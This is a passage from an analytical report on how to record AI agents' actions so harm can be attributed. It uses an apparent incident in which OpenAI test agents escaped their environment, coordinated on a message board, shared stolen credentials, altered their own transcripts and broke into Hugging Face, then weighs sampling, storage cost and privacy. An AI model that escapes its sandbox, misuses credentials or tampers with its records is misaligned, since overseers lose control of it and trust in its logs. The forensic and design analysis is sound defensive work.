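Much of this evidence survived by luck. The agents had taken over a computing environment belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them to its own platform's logs. It could not have arranged in advance for anyone to keep the agents' logs. The 17,600 actions are only the ones it could recover. That count comes with no estimate of what share of the agents' activity it covers, whereas Wijk and colleagues could estimate what share of the board's activity they had.

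In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data that its researchers had decoded from links on a public link-shortening service. The links had stayed online for more than two months. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had not known about the links, but that their contents duplicated material it already had. If so, its own reconstruction was fairly thorough, but the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that the contents matched.

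### Joining the two records

For several days, each company had only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. This was how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

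Two more details from Hugging Face's investigation confirmed the match: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Together, the credentials, the server name and the account tied the attack to OpenAI's research environment, but none of them could show which agent there had carried out a particular action.

The credentials were especially weak evidence about individual agents because many agents shared them, as with the database credential in the invented case. On 10 July one agent found 14 working credentials and posted them on the board, and over the next days agents also posted credentials taken from Hugging Face. A login record therefore identified only a Hugging Face user who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI had created a similar problem in its own systems, where many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential until early July.

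Hugging Face's summary of its timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. To work out which of some 700 agents took each action, an investigator has to match the commands in Hugging Face's logs with the tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts. Times alone would not be enough, because the recovered actions average nearly three a minute, and *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the timeline, shows a spike on 11 July. If an estimated time is off by a minute, several actions by different agents may fit it equally well, so the investigator also needs the text of the command.

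Names on the board were more useful than credentials, but they could also mislead because agents chose their own. The second agent's name began with PHASEONE, like the founder's. While the researchers had only 285 transcripts, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a large project. They learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually meant the main coordinator, only after OpenAI supplied the larger set. The agents also seem to have needed better proof of identity. On 13 July, agents posting under 19 names published keys that others could use to verify their messages, but they signed only 429 messages by the end of that day.

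### What a 1 per cent sample would have left

If OpenAI had kept a random 1 per cent of its agent runs, it would have had transcripts for about 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board and 7 of the 700 attackers. It would have had a 1 per cent chance of keeping the founder's transcript, and a one in 100 million chance of keeping the transcripts of all four agents described above (the founder, the coordinator, the one that posted the credentials and the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers).

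Such a sample would still have been useful. The chance that it contained no attacker is less than 0.1 per cent, so OpenAI could have confirmed that its agents were involved. Seven transcripts might also have been enough to learn roughly how the agents got out and whether they knew they were breaking the rules. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues investigated the second question with a random sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

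The board would also have survived, because it was not part of any trace. The investigators would have had tens of thousands of messages under invented names, and could have matched only about one in a hundred to a transcript. Their experience with 285 transcripts suggests they would have learned little from this. OpenAI had picked those transcripts for their relevance to the attack, and there were more than twenty times as many as in a 1 per cent sample. The investigators still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they had not yet discovered that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

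Tail sampling would probably have done better than a random sample, because the attack was conspicuous. A rule that keeps every run with an error would have kept most of the attacking runs. But agents in a hacking test often hit errors, so the rule would also have kept most of the other runs and saved little storage. With the 30-second default wait described earlier, the collector would also have decided whether to keep each run long before the agent found the board.

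### Reading the records

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were 3 million tokens, or about 2 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 130 hours for one transcript and nearly a hundred working years for all of them.

Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers estimate that this used about $400,000 in prepaid API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That comes to about $300 a transcript and covers many passes through the whole set, including twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only parts of it.

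The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for altered transcripts missed the changes in the founder's. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one omitted from its summary that an action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have. The counts of messages and transcripts are fairly safe from these problems because most came from simple text searches, but the judgments about motives and coordination are less safe.

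Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. A company that plans to have AI read its records after an attack should test beforehand whether the model will accept them.

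OpenAI also set the period the outside researchers could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. This scope left out the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI ran the searches that selected the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

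The attack happened in a test environment, and most companies that use agents would have weaker records. OpenAI built and ran the models, so it had their full reasoning. It regards this text as confidential and allowed the researchers to publish only thirty excerpts word for word. A bank using another company's model might never receive the model's reasoning. The runs also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, so the case is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave like this.

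Good records also did not lead to a quick response. On 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory had broken down, staff found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the message board's significance. It has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face,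 but it made this estimate after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

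## What does it cost to keep everything, in money and in privacy?

Investigators could trace most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts. If those 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens of about 4 bytes each, they would take up 15.6 GB. At the June 2026 rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, storing them would cost about 30 cents a month, whereas having AI models read them used about $400,000 in credits. A company would pay more for storage if it kept every run of every agent before knowing which ones will matter. The bill would depend mostly on whether it stores the same text many times and how quickly it wants to search it. Keeping everything also creates a privacy risk, which the company can reduce only by making the record less useful as evidence.

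### What ordinary services pay

Huang and colleagues report that one large e-commerce system at Alibaba produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day in February and March 2024. A pebibyte is about a million gibibytes (GiB). The five services with the most trace data stored 7,639 GB a day. At $0.50 per GiB per month, Huang and colleagues calculate that storing those traces in full would cost about $114,590 a month.

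That bill covers 30 days of traces (7,639 × 30 × $0.50). Keeping them for 400 days would cost about $1.5 million a month. For the whole e-commerce system, even 30 days would cost more than $290 million a month at the same rate, which helps explain why Alibaba samples. The paper doesn't explain how the volume for the five largest services relates to the total for the whole system. Divided among Alibaba's roughly 20,000 services, that total averages about 1 TB a day each, surprisingly close to the 1.5 TB average for the five largest.

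Storage is only one of four costs. The application uses processor time to generate the trace data, then sends it over the network. The receiving system usually indexes the data, so that an engineer can find a trace by its identifier or attributes, and then stores it. In load tests on one of Alibaba's production systems, ordinary tracing with 10 per cent head sampling raised processor use by only a little over 1 per cent but outgoing network traffic by 19.35 per cent. This agrees with the finding behind Hindsight that producing trace data uses few resources and moving it uses many.

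Huang and colleagues give no separate price for indexing. For comparison, Google Cloud charges about $0.02 per GiB per month for standard object storage, which holds files without indexing their contents. The $0.50 in the Alibaba calculation is 25 times as much. Much of the difference may pay for fast, searchable storage, but the paper does not state what its price includes.

### Why agent transcripts grow so quickly

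A web request typically leaves a trace of a few short spans, but the trace of an agent run can contain the same text many times. The software around the model usually resends the whole conversation with each call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight models on coding tasks, describes how each round carries forward all earlier prompts and responses unchanged. If a tracing tool saves the full input of every call, it saves the user's first request once per call.

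Suppose that each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first call then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Over n calls, the total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

which is 10.1 million tokens for 100 calls. A tool that stores each new piece once, along with a short list of the pieces that each call contained, needs to store only 200,000. If the run doubles to 200 calls, the second figure doubles to 400,000, but the first roughly quadruples to 40.2 million.

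At 4 bytes a token, a 100-call run takes up 40.4 MB if the tool saves every call in full and 0.8 MB if it saves each piece once. At 100,000 runs a day, the invented company would store about 4 TB a day the first way and 80 GB the second. After 400 days, it would hold 1,616 TB or 32 TB.

### What 400 days of transcripts would cost

The table gives the monthly price of storage once the company holds 400 days of transcripts. The Google Cloud prices are single-region list rates as of 22 June 2026. Archive storage is a cheaper class for data that customers rarely read.

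| Type of storage | Every call in full (1,616 TB) | Each piece once (32 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Standard | $30,100 | $600 |
| Google Cloud, Archive | $1,800 | $36 |
| Trace storage at the $0.50 rate used for Alibaba | $752,500 | $14,900 |

If each piece is stored once, keeping a run for 400 days in Standard storage costs about two hundredths of a cent. The run's 100 model calls process 10.1 million tokens. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, the run would cost about a dollar, roughly 5,000 times as much as keeping its transcript.

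Other charges can exceed the price of the storage space. Google Cloud charges $0.05 for every 1,000 files written to Archive storage. If the company writes one file for each run, this adds $150 a month to the $36. If it writes one file for each model call, it adds $15,000. Small files also raise the bill in some of Amazon's cheaper storage classes. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a minimum billable size of 128 KB for these classes, so a 500-byte log entry in its own file would cost as much as one about 250 times larger. The company can reduce both charges by bundling many entries into each file.

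Retrieving the whole 32 TB archive and sending it to an outside investigator over the internet would also cost the company about $4,900 at Google's rates for most destinations, compared with about $200,000 for the 1,616 TB. An investigator who already knew which file held the run could retrieve it for a fraction of a cent. Cheap storage is therefore practical for audits only if the company also keeps a small index showing which file records each action.

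#### What a tracing provider would charge

Tracing services often charge by the item, whatever its size. As of autumn 2026, Langfuse charges $8 per 100,000 units before volume discounts, and counts each trace and each observation within it as a unit. A run with 100 model calls uses at least 101 units, so the invented company would use about 303 million units a month and pay about $24,000. Recording 100 tool calls in each run as well would raise the bill to about $48,000. On Langfuse's two higher plans, that price covers the full 400 days.

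LangSmith's price is less certain. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026), a third-party guide, lists $2.50 per 1,000 traces with the basic 14-day retention and $5.00 with extended retention. Langfuse, a competitor, lists LangSmith's price as $5.00 per 1,000 basic traces, plus $2.50 to extend them. For 3 million extended traces a month, the company would pay $15,000 at the guide's prices or $22,500 at Langfuse's. Under the current limit for new traces, either amount would cover 180 days of retention instead of 400.

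Paying for every trace doesn't guarantee a complete record. LangChain limits each LangSmith trace to 25,000 steps and rejects any further steps. It also rejects data that exceeds a customer's hourly allowance, although its software tries to send the data again. An agent that runs for days, or hundreds of agents that become busy at once, could exceed these limits when an investigator would most want the record.

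At these rates, the usage charge for tracing every run is a hundred times the charge for tracing 1 per cent of them. That is a much stronger financial reason to sample than the price of disk space. But the charge pays for dashboards, search and evaluation tools, which engineers need for only some runs, so a company could send 1 per cent of its runs to the tracing service and write all of them to its own archive.

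### How large are real agent records?

The 10.1 million tokens are at the high end for a coding task. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) measured an average of 2.69 million tokens per task across 260 agent tasks, including text resent with each call. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports a total of 1.0 million tokens for each software issue an agent tried to fix. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, these figures correspond to runs of about 51 and 31 calls. Saving every call in full would take 10.8 MB or 4 MB per run, and the invented company would hold about 430 TB or 160 TB after 400 days.

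Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. In the runs that used more tokens, the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A few very long runs can account for much of the total storage, so a company that planned around a typical run would underestimate how much it needs.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports how much data agents leave on disk. In a working system that prepared quotations for a supply-chain company, the median task left 715 KB, but one task in ten left 81 MB or more. The operator reported about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, or about 56 MB a round. The median is close to the invented company's 0.8 MB and the average is above its 40.4 MB, but the measured figures include files the agents produced as well as records of what they did.

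Yu and colleagues also ran eight agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, on the same tasks. To test how records grow, they had agents read a 2 KB status file repeatedly. After 200 rounds, the records of one such run took up 323 MB. Resending the file's contents with each call would explain only about 40 MB, so the framework must also have saved much other text or saved the history several times per round. In the three frameworks that saved the full history at every step, storage grew somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of rounds, with exponents between 1.74 and 1.95. In frameworks that limited how much history they carried forward, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

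Larger records did not always contain better evidence. On a set of question-answering tasks, LangGraph produced an average of 5.10 MB of records per run and the OpenAI Agents SDK produced 0.33 MB, yet the researchers could reconstruct the conversation behind each model call from either. CrewAI produced about as much as the OpenAI SDK, 0.32 MB, but its records did not separate one call from the next. SmolAgents produced no records.

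Yu and colleagues then moved the records into a content-addressed store, which files each piece of text under its hash. When the same text arrives again, the store writes only a reference. The records shrank by a factor of between 4.8 and 32.7, and the researchers could still reconstruct every conversation they could reconstruct before. The worked example's saving of about 50 times is larger than any they measured, partly because their test runs were shorter and some frameworks already avoided much of the repetition.

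An operator can't assume that its storage system will find repeated text. When the researchers searched LangGraph's raw database files for repeated blocks, they found almost none, because the database had split the text across small pages. When they read the stored messages instead, they found that the average byte appeared about twelve times. Removing these copies may still leave some repetition, because an agent that opens the same file twice creates two separate tool results. In the coding runs that *TraceLite* (2026) examined, 41.75 per cent of tool results shared some text with another result in the same run.

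### Keeping the pattern of every trace

Alibaba's Mint saves space on ordinary traces by keeping the shared pattern of every trace but the variable values of only some. Suppose an application writes a span for a database command that adds a customer's order. Mint handles the span in five steps.

1. A program on the same machine separates the parts of the span that recur from the parts that vary. It compares the command word by word with earlier ones and groups those that are at least 80 per cent alike. The wording of the command becomes a pattern, and the customer number becomes a variable value. Mint sorts numbers into ranges, each three times as wide as the one before, such as 9 to 27 or 27 to 81.
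2. The program joins the spans from its machine that belong to the same trace and records which called which. If it has already seen this arrangement, it reuses the stored pattern.
3. It adds the trace's identifier to a Bloom filter attached to the pattern. A Bloom filter is a compact table of bits that shows whether an identifier has probably been added or definitely has not. It never misses an identifier that is there, but at Mint's default setting it wrongly reports a match about 1 per cent of the time.
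4. It holds the variable values in a 4 MB buffer in memory. If a sampling rule selects the trace, every machine sends its values to central storage. If no rule selects it, newer data eventually pushes the values out of the buffer.
5. Mint sends all the patterns and Bloom filters to central storage. When an engineer looks up an identifier, it checks the filters, finds the matching patterns and joins them into an outline of the trace. For a selected trace, it also fills in the original values.

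This works because many traces follow the same patterns. In one hour, a service at Alibaba produced 146,985 traces that fitted just eight patterns. On two open-source test applications, Mint reduced storage to an average of 2.7 per cent of the full volume and network traffic to 4.2 per cent. Huang and colleagues marked 5 per cent of the requests for full recording, so Mint used less storage than a tool that kept those 5 per cent uncompressed and discarded the rest. If the five large services at Alibaba achieved the same reduction in storage, their $114,590 bill would fall to about $3,100.

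For an unselected trace, an engineer can see which operations ran and in what order, but sees a placeholder instead of each variable value and a range instead of each number. According to Huang and colleagues, Alibaba's trace viewer can still do about 80 per cent of what it normally does with these outlines. The engineers who failed to find four-day-old traces could have used the outlines to see the path of each request.

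An investigator may need exactly the values that are missing, such as the name of the exported table, an email's recipient, a credential or a customer number. Payments of $2,500 and $6,500 would fall in the same range. She would also have trouble finding the trace, because engineers look up outlines by identifier, and a person who complains about an email doesn't know the identifier of the run that sent it. A Bloom filter can't list the identifiers added to it, but she could check identifiers from another log against it. If that log supplied all 100,000 runs from the day of the export, the filter for the export pattern would match every run that exported something, plus about 1,000 that did not. Mint can remove some false matches by checking whether the patterns from different machines fit together.

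Mint selects traces that follow rare paths, so it might keep the customer export in full if exports were unusual. But if one run in twenty exports something, the path is common and Mint will probably discard the table's name. An operator could avoid this by setting the software to always keep certain fields, such as recipients, table names and the caller's identity.

Mint would probably also save less space on agents than on web services. A model writes new text on each run and can choose its tools in a different order, so there may be far more patterns, and most of a transcript would count as variable values. Storing each piece of a transcript only once is a more promising way to save space, and it loses no data.

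### The case against keeping transcripts

Even if storage were free, a company might have good reasons not to keep everything its agents read and write. An agent usually reads far more than it acts on. To tell a customer when her order will arrive, the clerk's agent might retrieve her full record, including her address, phone number and past purchases, but use only the delivery date. The transcript contains the full record, so an engineer who is not allowed to open the customer database may be able to read it in the tracing tool.

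Agents also handle passwords, access keys and confidential documents. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents posted working credentials on their message board, so anyone who obtained a copy of the board before the companies replaced those credentials could have used them. A complete archive collects such material in one place. The invented company's 1 per cent sample holds about 14,000 runs at a time, but a 400-day archive would hold 40 million, so a thief who broke into the archive would get nearly 3,000 times as many.

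Almost all of those runs would be harmless. If one run in 10,000 did harm, the archive would contain 4,000 transcripts that an investigator might want and 39,996,000 that expose people to risk without helping anyone. Most of the people in the harmless transcripts don't know that the archive exists.

Some laws require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. LangChain cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy law as reasons to set retention periods. Deleting one person's details from 40 million transcripts is difficult, particularly if the company doesn't know where all the copies are. Yu and colleagues found that agents scatter data across working folders, session databases and hidden directories. A hash-chained log makes deletion even harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain.

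#### What a court can demand

A court can also order a company to keep records it promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The publishers argued that those conversations might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its commitments to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

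The duty to preserve new logs ended in late September 2025. The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote them had no connection to the dispute. To a critic of complete recording, this shows that a company cannot reliably promise to use an archive only to investigate harm by agents. But the publishers wanted the logs for the same reasons an investigator would. Nobody could tell in advance which conversations would matter, and deletion could remove the evidence for good.

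The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing them. Under OpenAI's standard terms for developers in 2025, the company kept this text for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and customers needed its approval for zero retention. Even 30 days would have been ten days too short for the invented complaint. Terms can differ between products and features, and a provider has the most reason to insist on keeping records for the models that could do the most damage, so a customer has to check the terms for the model it uses.

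Zero retention protects customers well because a provider can't lose or hand over text it doesn't have. It also prevents the provider from helping an investigator. The customer can still keep its own copy of the prompts, responses and tool calls, but if the provider doesn't share the model's full reasoning, there may be no record of it.

### Recording with less exposure

A company can keep evidence without letting everyone who uses the tracing tool read every transcript. Each way of doing this makes investigations harder or leaves some of the privacy risk in place.

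A company can remove sensitive details before storing the text. LangChain's *Pricing* lists redaction of personal data and secrets as a feature of its gateway, a service that passes requests between agents and models. Redaction works best for passwords and access keys, which an investigator rarely needs to read. It works less well for personal data, because a log with every name removed can't show whose details an agent leaked. The company could instead replace each name with the same code every time and store the list of codes elsewhere, which would let an investigator follow one customer through the record. Automatic redaction also misses some details. If each of 100,000 daily runs contained 20 personal details and the software caught 99 per cent of them, 20,000 a day would still enter the archive.

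Encryption with separate keys keeps the full text but restricts who can read it. The company could encrypt each customer's data with its own key and require two people to approve its use. A thief who copied the archive without the keys could not read it, but a court can order whoever holds the keys to use them. To erase a customer's data, the company could destroy that customer's key, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once. The hash chain stays intact if it covers the encrypted text. However, destroying the key also destroys the evidence, as does losing the key by accident. Encryption also makes broad searches harder. OpenAI found most of its agents' transcripts by searching thousands of runs for the location of the message board, and a company with separately encrypted records would have to decrypt all of them to do the same.

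An access log records who opened which transcript. AWS offers a feature that records the end user and the application for each access to stored data. Access logs discourage employees from reading transcripts out of curiosity and help a company find out what an intruder took. They don't limit what an investigator can see, but they don't prevent theft either, and if a thief uses an employee's credentials, the access will be recorded under the employee's name. The company also has to treat the access log itself as an audit record.

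A company can run the tracing software on its own machines, an option LangChain offers in its Enterprise plan. The transcripts then never reach the tracing provider, so a theft from the provider or a court order against it can't expose them. Theft or a court order could still expose the company's own archive. The company also has sole control of the evidence, which gives outsiders less reason to trust the log unless someone else holds a copy of its latest hash.

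Finally, the provider of an agent could store only a hash of each piece of text while its customer keeps the text. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a run with 100 pieces of text would need 3.2 KB. The invented company's 40 million runs would need 128 GB, which would cost less than $3 a month in Google's Standard storage. In a dispute, the customer produces the text and the provider hashes it again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the text since the provider recorded the hash.

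Short pieces of text need extra protection, because anyone who obtained the hash of a telephone number, for example, could hash every possible number until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and leaving that value with the customer.

If the customer deletes the transcript after 14 days, the provider can use the hash to prove that a particular text existed, but can't recover the text from it. The customer might also keep the transcript but refuse to hand it over, especially if it shows that one of its own employees told the agent to export the table. An investigator would then need a contract or a court order to get the text, or a record of the export from someone else.

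## Which mix of cost and coverage can support attribution?

A company can shrink its records by keeping fewer runs, keeping less about each run or deleting records sooner. Each method saves money and reduces privacy risk, but removes different evidence. The invented company has three options: selecting runs by risk, keeping everything, or keeping a short entry for every action and the full text of selected runs. Each option has supporters among researchers or in industry.

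### The three positions

The research supporting recording by risk is about computer security logs, which list the programs that start on a machine, the files they open and the network connections they make. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) reports that such logs can exceed a terabyte per machine per month and that companies often delete them within days. It proposes heavily compressing records of routine activity and keeping records of unusual activity in full. *FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) says that a complete log is better for security but cites evidence that analysts can often work with a reduced one. For ordinary web services, MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* similarly recommends a small random sample plus rules that keep errors, slow requests and rare operations.

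In the same guide, MLflow advises engineers not to sample agents, because a model rarely gives the same output twice and a lost trace may have been the only record of why an agent acted. MLflow makes a tracing tool for agents, so it benefits from this advice, and it offers no measurements. Research by Michael and colleagues also supports keeping everything. They consider an attacker who passes information through hidden channels, such as the timing of harmless-looking operations. Nobody can tell in advance which events will matter against such an attacker, so they count every deleted event as lost evidence. MLflow is right that a company can't recreate a lost run by repeating it, but an investigator may not need the whole transcript to establish which run exported a table.

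*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, defines the unit of an audit as an action that a policy could apply to, such as a tool call, a database query, an approval or a handover to another agent. It doesn't call for a record of everything that happens inside the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues follow a similar principle in their recorder, which keeps a fixed-size record of every event and stores the bulky content separately. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and machines, advises companies in *What breaks when observability models are too large to run* to keep the actor, tool, resource, decision and outcome of each action even if they sample the full content. It accepts coarse sampling of low-risk internal data, but not of privileged actions.

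### Can investigators work with reduced logs?

Michael and colleagues tested how much evidence remains after software reduces a security log. They treated the log as a graph in which each event links two things, such as a program and a file it read. An investigator starts from a suspicious event and follows the links back to its cause or forward to its effects. The team collected the logs of six known attacks, and two researchers marked the events that followed from the intruder's entry. The team then applied five reduction methods from the literature and their own work.

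They measured the surviving evidence in three ways. The strictest counts every event. Another counts only events that could have carried new information, so if a program writes to a file twice without reading anything in between, the second write doesn't count. The most lenient, which the table uses, counts only events that belong to the attack and don't also occur in normal operation. The log reductions come from a separate, much larger test log.

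| Method | What it removes | Reduction of the large log | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated reads and writes that carry no new information | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about things that no longer exist, such as deleted files | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox, the researchers' own method | Routine file activity, grouped by similar file names | 65% | 100% |
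| Dependence-preserving reduction (two versions) | Links that an investigator can do without when tracing causes, or causes and effects | 85% and 91% | 7–94% |

The methods that saved the most space did well on some attacks and very badly on others. Earlier studies would not have revealed this because they mostly showed only that an investigator could still answer one chosen question about one attack. Garbage collection did well here, but Michael and colleagues warn that it could remove the record of a network connection after it closes, even though stolen data may have left through it.

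LogApprox earned its perfect score on the most lenient measure, which assumes that an attacker's actions differ from normal ones. That assumption suits agents badly because their actions can look like ordinary work, as the export of the customer table does in our invented example. LogApprox also replaces file names that are at least 70 per cent alike with a single pattern. If an agent wrote a different customer list each day to files whose names differed only in the date, the reduced log might not show which list it wrote on the day in question. When Michael and colleagues counted all events that could have carried new information, LogApprox kept at least 90 per cent of them in four of the attacks but only 36 per cent in the worst case.

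LogApprox also keeps every event in which a program starts or connects to a network. These events take up little space, and investigators need them to follow an attack from one program or machine to the next. So even the best research example of recording by risk relies on a complete record of the events that connect the others, which makes it similar to the proposal for a short entry per action.

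Later work suggests a limit to how much of the log these methods can remove. Inam and colleagues combined eight of the methods and tested them on six datasets. The strongest method alone removed 87.3 per cent of the log and all eight together removed 90.7 per cent, so the methods largely remove the same events.

*Ellipsis* (2022) describes a method for reducing logs in real-time systems such as drones. An investigator can recover the order of a task's events and the arguments that the researchers consider relevant, but not the exact times or the sequence numbers that would reveal missing entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes software that removes near-duplicate entries and then signs the log to protect it against tampering. An auditor can check that nobody has altered the remaining entries, but not whether the software was right to drop the others. If an agent pays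 the same invoice twice, the software may drop the record of the second payment as a near-duplicate, even though that payment is the harmful one.

### Four designs for the invented company

*When is logging sufficient?* (Olegård, Axelsson and Li, 2025) proposes judging a log by the questions investigators can answer with it. It defines a system as ready for an investigation only with respect to the questions its designers anticipated. For the customer export, the investigator wants to know which run made it, who asked for it, what permission applied and why the agent made it.

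The table compares four designs at day 40, when the complaint arrives. The figures are illustrative and use the earlier assumptions of 100,000 runs a day and 0.8 MB of text per run, with each piece stored once. An action log records every action in a short entry, here 100 entries of one kilobyte each per run. The payload is the full prompts, arguments, results and any reasoning text behind an entry.

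| Design | Entry for the export at day 40 | Its payload at day 40 | Stored volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1%, kept for 14 days | Gone | Gone | 11 GB |
| Tail sampling that keeps 5%, for 14 days | Gone | Gone | 56 GB |
| Mixed design: action log for 400 days, all payloads for 14 days, payloads of the riskiest 5% of runs for 400 days | Survives | Survives only if the company classed the run as risky | 6.7 TB |
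| Complete archive for 400 days | Survives | Survives | 32 TB |

"Survives" assumes that the software recorded the export and that nobody destroyed the record. Keeping the samples for 400 days would not help much. The 1 per cent sample would grow to 320 GB and would have a 1 per cent chance of containing the export. The tail sample would grow to 1.6 TB, but would have at most a 5 per cent chance of containing the export if no rule fired on it.

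The mixed design needs 6.7 TB, of which the action log takes up 4 TB, the recent payloads 1.1 TB and the payloads of risky runs 1.6 TB. The log's entries are short, but it takes up the most space because there are so many of them. It would take up about 2 TB at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. If the company logged only the actions that change something outside the agent, at two per run, the log would take up 80 GB, but it would have no entries for queries that only read customer data.

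The mixed design doesn't save much money if the company stores each piece of text once. At Google's standard rate, the mixed design would cost about $125 a month, compared with $600 for the complete archive. If the tracing tool saves every model call in full, those costs rise to about $2,600 and $30,100. Privacy is a better reason to choose the mixed design. It would hold about 3.3 million full transcripts, compared with 40 million in the complete archive, so a theft or a court order would expose far fewer people's conversations.

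#### What an entry has to contain

The mixed design works only if the facts needed for attribution are in the entry and not just in the payload. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, the fixed-size entry contains the tool's name, the time and a hash of the payload, while details such as the arguments and the approval are in the payload. If the company divided its data the same way and deleted payloads after 14 days, an investigator could later prove that an export tool ran at a certain time, but not which table it exported or who had asked for it.

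The company would therefore have to put more into the entry, and NHIMG's list of actor, tool, resource, decision and outcome is a good start. For the export, the entry should also identify the run, the person or agent that requested it, and the approval or permission that applied. This should all fit in a kilobyte. The investigator could then find the run on day 40 by searching for exports of the customer table, and see on whose behalf it was working.

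She might still not know why the run made the export. Suppose the entry names a clerk as the requester. The clerk may have asked for the whole table, or asked a simple question that the agent misunderstood. The agent may also have followed an instruction that someone else hid in a web page, and the entry would still connect the export to the clerk. The action log alone therefore can't always settle attribution, and a careless reader could blame the wrong person.

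Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field that lists the sources the agent had retrieved, with a hash of each one. If the company put this list in the entry, the investigator could look up the web page and check whether its hash still matches. This works only while somebody has an unchanged copy of the page.

### When the company misjudges the risk

Suppose the company correctly classes 80 per cent of its harmful runs as risky. On day 40, one in five harmful runs has an entry but no payload to explain it. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, there are 4,000 harmful runs in 400 days, and the company would lose the payloads of about 800. It would keep the payloads of 2 million runs to preserve the other 3,200.

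The loss is smaller if we average over all discovery delays, because every payload is kept for at least 14 days. Under the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 30 days, 37 per cent of harms are discovered within that time. The chance that a harmful run's payload still exists at discovery is therefore 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.8, or about 87 per cent. If the company recognised only 20 per cent of harmful runs, the chance would be about 50 per cent. These averages are probably too optimistic, since the harms that a classifier misses may well be the ones that people take longest to notice.

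The mixed design gives the company much more time to judge a run than ordinary tail sampling does, because the company can revise its judgment for 14 days. It could score each run at the end of the run and again on day 13, perhaps with a better model or news of a similar incident elsewhere. A run that looked harmless on its own may look suspicious once twenty others have sent data to the same address.

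A rule that classed every run with an export as risky would certainly keep the payload of the customer export. But if one run in twenty exports something, this rule would use up the whole 5 per cent. The company would have nothing left for misdirected emails or payments unless it narrowed the rule to tables with personal data or paid for a larger share. Each extra percentage point of runs adds 0.32 TB of payloads over 400 days.

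### Recording at the tool or inside the agent

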